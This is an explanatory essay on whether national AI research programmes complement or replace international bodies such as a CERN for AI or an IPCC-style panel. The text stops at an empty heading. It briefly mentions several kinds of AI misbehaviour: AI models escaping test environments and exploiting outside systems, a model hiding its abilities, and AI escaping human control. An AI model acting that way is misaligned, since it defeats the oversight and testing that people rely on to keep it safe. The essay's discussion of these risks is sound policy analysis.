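# Do national AI research programmes complement or replace international research institutions?

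## What does it mean for national and international AI research to complement or replace each other?

A national artificial intelligence (AI) programme is research that one country's government funds and directs. Some states and provinces run smaller programmes of their own. An international research institution is a body that several governments jointly fund and govern to conduct, commission or assess research. A science minister with extra money to spend has to choose between the country's own AI programme and a joint institution. A recent European example of the second option is RAISE, a joint effort to use AI in science. Europe launched it at a summit in Dublin on 15 October 2026 with an initial €107 million, as Breizh-Info reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

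A joint international laboratory complements national programmes if it makes their researchers more productive, for example by building tools they can use. Its growth is then a reason for countries to spend more on their own programmes. If the laboratory does work that national teams would have done anyway, it replaces them, and its growth is a reason to spend less.

### Complements and substitutes

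Economists call two efforts complements when more of one raises the value of adding to the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used the idea to explain why Japanese business practices that worked well together often failed when firms elsewhere copied them one at a time. To apply their definition to research, let B(n, m) be the benefit a country gets when national spending is n and international spending is m. The value of one more unit of national spending is the slope of B as n increases. The mixed partial derivative ∂²B/∂n∂m, or cross-effect, measures how that slope changes as m rises. The two efforts are complements if the cross-effect is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If it is zero, the country can set its national research budget without considering international spending.

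A country either joins a joint laboratory or stays out. Milgrom and Roberts also cover such all-or-nothing choices, by comparing what one choice adds with and without the other. Suppose a national programme is worth 3 to a country outside the laboratory. If the programme would be worth 5 to the same country as a member, the programme and the laboratory are complements. If it would be worth only 1, they are substitutes.

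The relation is symmetric, so if the joint laboratory raises the value of national programmes, those programmes also raise the value of the laboratory. It does not determine whether either effort is worth its price, since two substitutes can both be useful and a complement can still cost too much. In everyday speech, however, "complementary" often means little more than "both useful".

### A worked example

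Suppose a government treats m as fixed by other countries' decisions and chooses n to maximise its benefit minus the cost of its own spending.

In one world, the benefit is √(n + m) and each unit of national money costs 0.05 on the same scale. The government keeps spending until the last unit adds exactly 0.05 to the benefit. The slope of the square root, 1/(2√(n + m)), equals 0.05 when n + m = 100, so the country wants a total of 100, regardless of who supplies it.

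In another example, the benefit is √(n × m) and each unit costs 0.5. The slope with respect to n is ½√(m/n), which equals 0.5 when n and m are equal, so the country wants to match whatever the international institution spends.

| International spending (m) | National spending (n) if the benefit is √(n + m) | National spending (n) if the benefit is √(n × m) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 |

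If the benefit depends on the sum of national and international spending, the rise in international spending, m, cuts national spending by 40. Total spending stays at 100 because the international money crowds out an equal amount of national money. If the benefit depends on the product of the two, the same rise in m increases national spending by 40, and the total doubles from 80 to 160. The unit costs differ between the two cases only to give round numbers. The formula for the benefit determines whether national spending rises or falls.

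National and international research can either replace or complement each other. Two teams that run the same test on the same AI model largely replace each other, because once the international team has published its score, a second run adds little beyond a check on the first. A joint institution that builds an expensive instrument for national groups complements their work, since the instrument produces nothing without skilled users and they produce nothing without it. Milgrom and Roberts point out that, with complements in general, each step may be worthless on its own even where both together would be worthwhile, so governments can get stuck with little of either kind of research.

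Contributions to a common pot can be substitutes or complements, depending on how the benefit grows with the total. With the square root they are substitutes, because it flattens as the total grows. Milgrom and Roberts show that they are complements where the benefit rises faster than the total. Suppose a computing cluster is of no use until 100 has gone into it. One country's 60 is then worth nothing until somebody else puts in 40. Once the cluster is running and further money buys less and less, the same contributions become substitutes, so the relationship can change as an institution grows.

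Theory predicts the one-for-one cut when contributions simply add together, but people do not quite behave that way. In Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, theory implied that contributions funded by a tax would completely displace voluntary giving. The displacement was only partial, which Andreoni took as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. The experiment did not study governments, but ministers may also value research at home for its own sake, which would limit free riding (leaving others to pay).

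The closest large body of evidence is about whether public research money complements or replaces private research money. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical studies. They explain that public money can draw in private money by training a firm's staff in the latest science, paying for test facilities that later projects reuse, and improving the firm's ability to absorb what others discover. Public money can also replace private money, because a firm may simply let the government pay for work it had planned to do itself. The thirty or so studies leaned towards complements, but David and colleagues called the findings ambivalent overall and attributed much of the confusion to researchers not specifying which policy change they meant. Arguments about AI have the same problem, because "an international institution"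 can mean very different things.

### Four forms of international institution

A central laboratory gathers staff and equipment in one place. The standard example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954 to pool money and expertise for machines beyond the means of any one country. Chatham House, the London policy institute, counted 23 member states in a 2024 essay on whether AI needs its own CERN. Each state has one vote on the governing council. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories contributed to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, so even a central laboratory relied heavily on institutions elsewhere, whatever its long-term effect on national laboratories. Proposals for AI are similarly large. *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, called for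 €30–35 billion over three years for computing infrastructure.

In a distributed network, separate laboratories keep their own staff and budgets but share plans, results or standards. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have formed such a network. Its initial members were nine countries and the European Union, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and their technical experts planned to meet for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024.

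An assessment panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which periodically brings scientists together to set out what climate research has established. One of its assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a study of possible global bodies for AI. Such a panel can hardly replace national research, since it would have nothing to assess without it. The study lists the relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI as one obstacle to creating a similar panel for AI.

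A jointly owned development project would build advanced AI systems itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train the most capable models at heavily guarded sites. Belfield presents it as an alternative to projects controlled by a single government or a large technology company. Of the four forms, this one most directly threatens to replace national efforts, because members would have to decide what to do with their existing projects.

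### Four tasks

Whether national and international AI research complement or replace each other also depends on the kind of work. Compute is the computing power that developers and scientists need to train, run and study AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Risk research aims to find, measure or reduce the harms AI may cause. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that companies have little commercial reason to do much of it, so it depends largely on public money. Once the findings are published, researchers in any country can read them. Two programmes therefore tend to replace each other when they study the same question, and to complement each other when one can build on the other's findings.

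Model testing examines particular AI systems for dangerous abilities or failures, and it depends on the access developers give testers. Some tests need only API access, which lets testers send a model questions and receive its answers. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, though *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that this research may not need the newest and most sensitive models. A second institute that repeats a test adds little, but an agreed method makes every institute's results easier to compare. A joint body could therefore make national testing more valuable by writing methods, but might make it less valuable by running the tests itself.

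When national and international programmes supply compute to scientists, their contributions come closer to simply adding up. An hour on a national machine does much the same job as an hour on an international one for a researcher who can use either, but not every researcher has that choice. Frazier notes that the proposed National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for American researchers, would serve only users based in the United States or affiliated with an American organisation. A joint international facility might therefore replace national compute in a rich country but be the only compute available to scientists in a poorer one.

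A computing facility that is generous by the standards of university science can still be far too small to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had over 1,000 times more compute than universities and that no university could build a system to match industry's. Belfield estimated that if the trend in training continued to 2030, the data centre for a single frontier model would require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Two half-funded frontier projects also can't achieve what one fully funded project could, whereas two half-sized scientific clusters are roughly as useful as one full-sized cluster. Security matters more for frontier AI too, because anyone who stole the model's weights would have the result of all that spending.

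One institution could take on several of these tasks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an assessment panel and a joint safety laboratory as an obvious pairing. A government could sensibly support one part of such a body and keep the other part's work at home.

### Three claims that people run together

Some people think national programmes are enough, and that a joint institution would add too little to be worth its cost. Testing this claim means identifying the work that would go undone without a joint institution.

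Frazier takes a weaker position, that national programmes are useful but not enough. Frazier writes that neither the American research resource nor CalCompute, a public computing cloud that a California state senator proposed, is a "bad" idea, but that they are insufficient for the research needed to reduce AI's risks around the world. This claim concerns how much the programmes can achieve, not the cross-effect, so it does not support cutting them. International bodies can also be insufficient. Experts brought together by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and an Oxford institute concluded that no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. Chatham House says that a CERN for AI would not replace national regulation, but this leaves open whether it would replace national research, since a country could keep all its rules while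 closing its laboratories.

The strongest objection to national programmes is that they take money, chips or researchers that a joint institution needs. Because this objection is about scarce supplies, it can hold even when the two efforts are complements. David and colleagues note that when an input such as trained researchers is in limited supply, new public spending can push up its price and so displace other research. In the worked example, suppose n and m count researchers instead of money, and the benefit is √(n × m). When the international institution grows from 40 researchers to 80, a country that pays 0.5 for each researcher also wants to grow from 40 to 80. But if the institution's hiring pushes the price up to about 0.71, the country stays at 40. The cross-effect on the benefit is still positive, but the higher price has cancelled its effect on national hiring.

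The formula is symmetric in n and m, so a national hiring drive could hold back an international institution in the same way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also warns that a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies building frontier models, where some of the best safety work may have to happen. If one programme loses staff after another expands, that is weak evidence that the two do the same job, because they may have been competing for the same few people.

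## Can national and state programmes study AI's risks well enough on their own?

Frazier thinks national and state programmes cannot study AI's risks well enough on their own, because this research needs a great deal of money, many kinds of expertise, and independence from governments and companies. In Frazier's view, state and national bodies are short of all three, while an international body could pool its members' resources. Frazier therefore recommends treating purely national or state efforts as "back-up plans".

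Calling a national programme a back-up goes further than Frazier's claim that the American programmes are useful but insufficient. A back-up is most valuable when the main system fails, so the term implies that the programme is a substitute for the international body. An insufficient programme could just as easily be a complement. Which description fits depends on what the national programmes lack.

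### Research before rules

Frazier's larger point is that governments should first pay for research into a technology's risks, then write rules based on the findings, and then fund new research on whatever remains unclear. Frazier calls this the research-regulation cycle and takes car safety as the model. In the United States, the federal road safety agency and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which grew out of insurers' interest in safer cars, study accident reports and design crash tests around the weaknesses they find. Regulators then tighten their standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

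The cycle started late for cars, and for decades people mostly learned about their dangers from accidents. Frazier expects AI regulation to come in any case, but worries that without earlier research it will be a reaction to the most recent accident.

Frazier judges risk research by how many experiments it includes, how easily policymakers can use the results, and how much of the risk it covers, including harms in other countries and in the future. Even a large programme may neglect risk research if its funders expect new products.

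Frazier makes this complaint about the two American proposals. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind CalCompute, promoted it as a way to help small businesses and academics. His bill allowed private donations, and Frazier feared that donors would steer the research. According to Frazier, the federal task force for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) wanted $2.6 billion to start and just under $1 billion a year afterwards, to serve about 19,000 users on some 2,300 projects. Frazier expected Congress to want economic and geopolitical returns on that money, and noted that the task force had written about keeping American "dominance" in AI.

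### Money

CalCompute's history since then largely bears out the worry about money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill in September 2024. A year later California passed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also revived CalCompute, but only as a plan. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB53* provides for 14 unpaid consortium members to design a computing cluster, and that part of the law takes effect only if the state sets money aside for it.

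California left CalCompute out of its budget at a review in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the responsible state agency then formed a consortium with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven Californian universities and from Empire AI, a computing initiative for researchers in New York. In Manifund's *calcompute framework report research funding*, a group asks for donations to write the report that the law requires. The report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, and must estimate what CalCompute would cost and suggest who might pay for it. The cluster still has no machines or agreed price, more than three years after Wiener first proposed it.

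The Governor of California (2025) described the state as the world's fourth-largest economy and home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies. Frazier is right that no American state could match the billions that Meta was spending on chips (Meta helped fund the series in which Frazier's paper appeared, though it had no say over topics, authors or editing). But California could surely pay for a planning report and a modest research cluster. So far it has lacked the will more than the money, and an international body would also depend on its members' will.

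Other public money in California is going towards AI projects that don't study the technology's risks. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent AI network. They hope it will cost much less than commercial services, which could make it a sensible purchase.

The same is true of most of the federal effort. Frazier points out that a Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but was much vaguer about plans for studying the dangers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, set up 18 AI research institutes in 2020 and 2021. Each could receive up to $4 million a year, according to *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford proposal by Zhang, Lawrence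 and colleagues. The NSF opened a pilot version of NAIRR in January 2024, with technology companies donating some of the computing time. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is meant to link the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up discovery. Researchers studying AI's risks might be able to use NAIRR or the Genesis Mission, but neither exists mainly for that purpose.

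The sums below cover different periods and different kinds of work, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Programme or proposal | Type | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian community colleges' AI network | State, requested | $21 million for one year | KQED |
| NSF's 18 AI research institutes | National | Up to $4 million a year each | Zhang and colleagues |
| RAISE | European | €107 million to start | Breizh-Info |
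| NAIRR | National, requested | $2.6 billion to start | Frazier |
| A CERN for AI | International, proposed | €30–35 billion over three years | International Center for Future Generations |
| Data centre for one frontier model, if the trend continued to 2030 | Commercial, estimated | Hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment | Belfield |

An international programme's budget can be smaller than a national one's. Europe launched RAISE with a small fraction of what the NAIRR task force wanted for a single country. The proposed CERN for AI would be far larger, at €10 billion or more a year, which is among the largest budgets anyone has proposed for a joint laboratory. That is still perhaps a third of the capital spending that Meta alone reported for 2024, about $39 billion, though not all of Meta's spending was for AI. A laboratory with that budget would probably fail if it had to keep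 up with the leading companies in building models.

A national programme does not have to match AI companies' spending to study risks. A crash-test laboratory can find a car's faults without owning a car factory. Similarly, $1.1 million would pay for a serious study of a finished AI model, though not for training a rival to it. Some safety research does need large training runs, which a joint facility could carry out and a small national programme can't. For much of the other research, the gap between public and commercial spending matters less than Frazier suggests.

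The crash-test comparison doesn't hold for access, because anyone can buy a car and drive it into a wall, but an AI company can refuse to let outsiders examine its model closely. More money doesn't solve that problem, whether it comes from one government or several.

### Expertise

Frazier's second premise rests on the fact that no country has a monopoly on AI talent. The ten countries that published the most AI papers between 1997 and 2017 included India, Spain and South Korea as well as the United States and China. AI projects need data engineers, machine-learning specialists, designers and managers, and a single state might struggle to hire all of them. Wiener acknowledged when introducing an early version of the California bill that the state government had limited capacity to audit AI systems.

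The publication counts are weak evidence here. They stop in 2017, before the current generation of models, and they measure papers, not the number of people who could test a frontier system. A country could rank low on the list and still have enough experts to staff a good institute.

Frazier's own example suggests the number of researchers need not be large. At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, fewer than ten research engineers and scientists design and run the crash tests on new car models, and on average they have worked there for decades. Policymakers rely on the results because the team has done one job well for a long time.

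National governments have also shown that they can build teams able to test advanced AI. Britain created its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and other countries, including Japan and Canada, also set up institutes. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Frazier's paper came out just before those tests. The tests are strong evidence that a national body can have the expertise to examine a frontier model, though they don't prove that two institutes can study every important risk.

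California has relied on outside experts. When Newsom asked for advice on strengthening the state's AI laws, the four advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the American AI Safety Institute. Outside advisers can help write a report, but testing new models month after month requires a permanent staff, and the state has not yet shown that it can hire and keep such people at salaries that compete with industry's.

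Frazier's argument about coverage is stronger. An American institute has good reason to study whether a model could help an attacker break into an American power company, but much less reason to study how it might affect an election in Ghana. Frazier thinks life scientists neglected the risks of new biotechnology for poorer countries partly because they needed to please their funders and political supporters. Something similar could happen with AI. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that an AI tool for healthcare needs data from around the world to work fairly for patients everywhere.

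An international institution complements national institutes by widening the range of risks studied, because it can bring in researchers, languages and data that no single institute has. Doubling the budget of the British or American institute would not have the same effect, because neither is accountable to the people facing the risks it would overlook.

### Independence

Frazier expects state and national programmes to serve their governments' economic and strategic aims. That would discourage foreign experts and companies from helping, and might put off citizens who don't want their work to be used in weapons. Frazier hopes that an international body, with no trade or state secrets to protect, could publish its methods and findings more freely.

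CalCompute is now a partial exception. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis described its purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing. Under SB 53, the cluster should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research that benefits the public and giving more people access to computing power. According to StateScoop, the state's Government Operations Agency went further in November 2026, seeking a publicly owned CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security flaws. This is close to what Frazier said was missing.

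The agency also suggested funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers will pay private verification organisations. Under a separate law, these organisations will check AI systems for safety. Companies would still supply the money, but a company that disliked a finding could not threaten to withdraw it, as it could with a voluntary donation. However, the income would depend on how much checking took place, and the surcharge is still only a recommendation. SB 53 lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute if the university hosts it, so Frazier's concern about donors remains.

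California has other ties to the companies that researchers would be testing. The state has negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for its agencies, and the University of California has agreed a deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. These deals give parts of the state a practical reason to stay on good terms with both firms, though neither is evidence that anyone has interfered with research.

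An international body can lose its funding, just as a national institute can, if it depends heavily on a single large member. The IPCC, the climate assessment panel, relies on voluntary contributions from about 25 countries. Frazier recounts that the Trump administration ended American funding in 2017, removing $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating expenses. Other countries and the panel's reserves covered the gap.

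CERN has better protection. Frazier notes that contributions are based on the size of each member's economy, and that some governments pay from foreign policy budgets, which are less likely to be cut suddenly. Elliot Jones, in the essay for Chatham House, adds that CERN's legal status as an intergovernmental organisation gives it privileges and immunities that no national laboratory has.

An endowment is another option, and two countries can set one up without a global treaty. In the 1970s, the United States and Israel endowed a science foundation that pays for research mainly from investment income. It has supported more than 13,000 grantees. But the two governments haven't added to the endowment since 1984, and Zhang and colleagues report that the foundation considers the rising cost of research its greatest challenge.

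A research body's independence comes from its rules about who pays, who chooses the projects and who can stop publication. A national programme can adopt some of those rules, but it can't easily persuade people in other countries that it has no national interest. An international institution can do that more easily, which is its clearest advantage.

### Why Frazier prefers a panel to a laboratory

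Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work and that an assessment panel like the IPCC is more feasible. Yet Frazier's premises seem to favour the laboratory, because if data, chips and experts are scarce, the natural answer is to gather them in one place.

The objections to a laboratory are mostly political. A small group of neighbouring countries with similar values founded CERN soon after the Second World War for a clear scientific purpose. They could bar military work from it because particle collisions had no obvious use in weapons. AI has many military and commercial uses, and governments want to lead in it. Frazier also doubts that governments would agree on what the laboratory should do, since one might want it only to test models that companies submit, while another might want it to invent ways of making them safer.

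Even friendly countries find this sort of sharing difficult. Frazier cites a study of US-Japanese cooperation, which found that American law stopped Japanese citizens from contributing to sensitive US-sponsored research. Even if that were settled, the two countries would still have different rules on protecting information.

A panel would need much less from its members because it would run no experiments. Governments nominate experts, and the panel chooses authors from the nominees. Outside experts then comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. For one part of the IPCC's fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. The whole assessment drew more than 142,000 comments. The process is slow, but governments that take part will find the conclusions harder to dismiss.

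Frazier doesn't think an AI panel could simply copy the IPCC. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each assessment, and an AI panel would have to report far more often. Climate scientists volunteer their time, but an AI panel would probably have to pay its experts, who have many well-paid alternatives. It might also need computing equipment to check the research it reviews.

The choice of a panel weakens Frazier's argument about money. The IPCC once lost $2 million, which was almost half of its operating budget, so the whole budget was under about $5 million. An AI panel with ten times that budget would still have far too little money to supply researchers with the data and chips that Frazier says they lack. It would instead make better use of research that others had already paid for.

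Most of those others would be national and state programmes, along with universities and companies. The panel would depend on them for its material, so it couldn't treat them as mere back-ups. More national research on AI's risks would make the panel's reports more useful, and national funders could use a good report to see which questions remained open. Frazier's preferred institution would therefore complement national research, despite the remark about back-up plans.

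### The Stanford institute and the CERN for AI

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, a laboratory at an American university that would bring together the United States and allied democracies. A commission on AI and national security had recommended such an institute in 2021. It would cover basic science, practical applications and the governance of AI, so risk research would be only one part of its work.

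The NSF would pay to set up the institute, and member governments would then contribute money, staff, data or equipment according to their resources. Members would choose the broad research priorities together, but an independent academic committee would select the projects. The institute would do mostly unclassified work so that foreign researchers could join without an American security clearance. The NSF's existing institutes could serve as satellite centres, and visitors would come for workshops, fellowships and short residencies.

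Zhang and colleagues expect this to strengthen research at home. Visiting scientists would take skills and contacts home, and each country would benefit from the others' strengths. They cite an analysis of ten large research producers (nine countries and the European Union) from 2010 to 2019. International papers were more likely than domestic ones to be among the most highly cited in their field, and those with authors from four or more countries did best. That doesn't show that collaboration made the research better. Strong scientists may find it easier to attract foreign partners, and authors in several countries have more colleagues abroad who might cite their paper.

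The proposal is also meant to reduce duplicate spending on AI equipment. If members share one secure computing centre, some will not need to build their own. The institute could therefore replace some national computing facilities while making national researchers more productive.

The proposed institute would not be very independent by Frazier's standards. The United States and "like-minded" countries were to found it, and one of its stated aims was to reinforce American leadership in AI. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the United States pick the chair. That might be a fair return for paying the start-up costs, but a Chinese company or a government outside the group would have little reason to regard the institute as neutral.

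In an essay for Chatham House, Jones considers a more specialised body, a CERN for AI that would study safety without necessarily building models. It could produce things that companies have little reason to supply, such as shared tests of reliability, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Some supporters hope it would give researchers an alternative to a career in industry. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute at the time, favoured an international research institution, so he evidently did not think that national institutes were enough.

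The essay is more cautious than the proposals it discusses. Computing equipment is modular, so a laboratory could expand faster than CERN, which took a decade to build its largest collider. But many of AI's harms appear only when people use a system in a particular setting, and a central laboratory might miss them. Jones shares the worry that such a laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, and adds that those companies might gain influence over it because they have more money and knowledge.

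Access to the most capable models could be the biggest difficulty. A laboratory that did not build them would have to rely on companies to show it how theirs worked. Jones suggests that an international body might be uniquely placed to negotiate such access, because it could compare models from several firms. The leading companies had made voluntary promises to give selected researchers access, but Jones doubts that these will mean much unless regulation backs them up. An international research institute can't impose that regulation itself, so its members would have to pass it at home.

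### Should rules come before research?

Some campaigners for an AI treaty think this whole debate is a distraction. They believe governments already know enough to act but lack the political will and a means of enforcement. A new research centre could document a company's dangerous behaviour in detail and have no power to stop it. Setting up the centre might even let politicians look busy while they put off harder decisions.

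These campaigners want governments to agree first on things no AI developer may do, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They point out that the European Union passed its AI Act before settling every technical detail. Governments also signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and added firm limits on the chemicals that damage it two years later.

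Governments signed the first ozone treaty before the science was complete, but they already had more than a decade of research to draw on. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's new AI law, SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they regulate AI too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by making regulation produce the evidence. Developers decide how to manage the risks but have to disclose what they are doing, and public bodies can check their claims. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues still want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI, because disclosures are of limited use to a government that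 can't judge them.

Without waiting long for the results, California Governor Newsom's office published recommendations for much tougher rules in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. The governor's office justified the urgency by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

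The timing gives the campaigners some support. SB 53 does not require the state's first annual summary of safety incidents until January 2027, so the recommendations came before one of the law's main pieces of evidence existed. Public incidents seem to have moved the governor faster than a research programme would have. Frazier feared that AI regulation would develop this way, with each accident prompting the next set of rules.

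But enforcement on this scale would need a lot of research to work out which tests reveal a dangerous ability and how to tell whether a developer's shutdown procedure would work in an emergency. An inspector who can't answer such questions has to rely on what the company says. The campaigners may be right that a research centre without powers would achieve little by itself, but the inspectorate they want would be one of the main users of its research.

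National and state governments also control evidence that an international institution would want. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. No international research body can compel companies to report incidents like this. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but the state will produce an annual summary of them. The summary will be anonymized and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Scientists on an international panel would see only this summary unless California found a lawful way to show them more.

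## Do countries cut their own research when an international body does it for them?

Once an international body publishes its findings about an AI risk, any government can read them, including one that paid nothing towards the work. Economists call such knowledge a public good. Whiteside (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives its two usual features: one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can shut others out. A lighthouse, the standard example, warns every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it.

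Suppose a study of a new AI risk costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of 20 countries. Together they would gain 60, but no country would pay 10 by itself for a benefit of 3. If all 20 split the bill, each would pay 0.5 and come out 2.5 ahead. Each would gain even more by refusing to pay if the others still funded the study. A joint institution can prevent this free riding by making contributions compulsory. But a member that has paid its share may then decide that it no longer needs its own researchers.

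Several AI researchers have applied the idea of a public good to AI safety. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2025) argues that very powerful systems could help weak actors cause chaos, concentrate power among strong ones, or escape human control. Because these dangers are global, he wants the world to manage such systems as a global public good. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, calls for faster investment in safety research so that it can keep up with commercial progress. Underinvestment is what one would expect of a public good that everybody wants and too few people pay for. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, are more cautious and ask whether the concept fits, comparing AI safety with climate change,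 nuclear safety and global health.

The idea of a public good fits some parts of AI better than others. A published method for testing models is fully a public good, but a company's model is not, because the company can refuse access. Computing time is not one either, because an hour given to one scientist is unavailable to another. So a government could agree that safety knowledge is a global public good and still not know whether to keep its own research programme.

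### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions (x₁ + x₂ + …). Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could also be the largest single contribution (max(x₁, x₂, …)) or the smallest (min(x₁, x₂, …)). Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods in much the same way, into those that depend on the combined efforts of all states, those that a single state or a small group can provide, and those that depend on whichever states contribute least.

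Suppose a national programme contributes 30 and an international one contributes 50.

| Rule | Amount available | If the national programme adds 10 | If the international programme adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Best effort | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Weakest effort | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Under the best-effort rule, the extra national 10 achieves nothing because the national programme is still behind. The same 10 would have helped if the international programme had contributed only 20. International growth has therefore made national spending less valuable, so the two efforts are substitutes. Under the weakest-effort rule, they are complements. If both programmes contributed 30, adding 10 to the national one alone would achieve nothing, but it would help once the international programme had moved ahead. Under the total-effort rule, the answer depends on whether the benefit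 flattens out as the sum grows.

How thoroughly a chatbot is tested across languages depends mostly on total effort. If one institute tests it in Hindi and another in Swahili, the coverage adds up, and it makes little difference whether the testers work for an international body or for their own governments. A joint body is useful mainly for collecting the money, since each government may otherwise wait for others to pay. Supplying compute to scientists is similar.

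Once one team has published a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, every institute can use it, and nine worse methods add very little. A single institution suits this kind of task well, especially if the research needs equipment that no member could afford alone. The case for this is weaker while nobody knows which approach will succeed, because several teams may have a better chance than one.

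If several countries hold copies of a model's weights, keeping them secret depends on the country that guards its copy least well, because a thief needs only one. An excellent security laboratory in one country can't make up for a badly guarded data centre in another. An international body could set minimum standards and train people in the countries furthest behind, but each country would still have to guard its own copy.

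Free riding should be most common under the best-effort rule, where a country can copy the leader, and least common under the weakest-effort rule, where a country that does too little reduces everyone's protection, including its own. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which people contributed one after another. The results strongly confirmed it.

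Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, asked groups to reach a target without telling them exactly where it was. This uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-effort rule, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Governments protecting model weights would be in a similar position, as they can't be sure how much security will stop a determined thief.

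Cutting national research can therefore be reasonable if only the best effort counts and a joint laboratory is already making it. In that case, a minister who closes a weaker national team saves money and loses little. Some best-effort tasks don't need a joint laboratory either. If the study that cost 10 were worth 12 to one large country, that country would have reason to pay for it alone, and the other 19 could read the results.

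### Why a country still needs its own researchers

All of this assumes that a country can use a result as soon as somebody publishes it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal questioned that assumption for companies in two papers in 1989 and 1990. They argued that research creates new products for a firm, but that its staff also learn enough from doing research to recognise, understand and use what others discover, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A firm that closed its laboratory to rely on its rivals' discoveries might soon be unable to understand them.

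The same argument works for governments. Suppose an international institute publishes 100 useful findings a year. A country without specialists can apply 10 of them, while a country with a small expert team can apply 40, so the team is worth 30 findings. If the institute doubles its output and the proportions stay the same, the country can apply 20 findings without the team and 80 with it, so the team is worth 60. The institute's growth has doubled the value of having researchers at home, even if they make no discoveries themselves.

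If the team also does original research, the institute may make some of the same discoveries first, which would make that part of the team's work less valuable. Which effect is larger depends on how much effort it takes to make a foreign result useful at home. A few competent engineers could probably act on a warning about a specific flaw in a model. But to judge whether the model gives safe advice in the country's own hospitals, a government would need people who know the language and the medical guidelines and can rerun the tests, or it would have to rely on the institute's judgement.

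### The international crop centres

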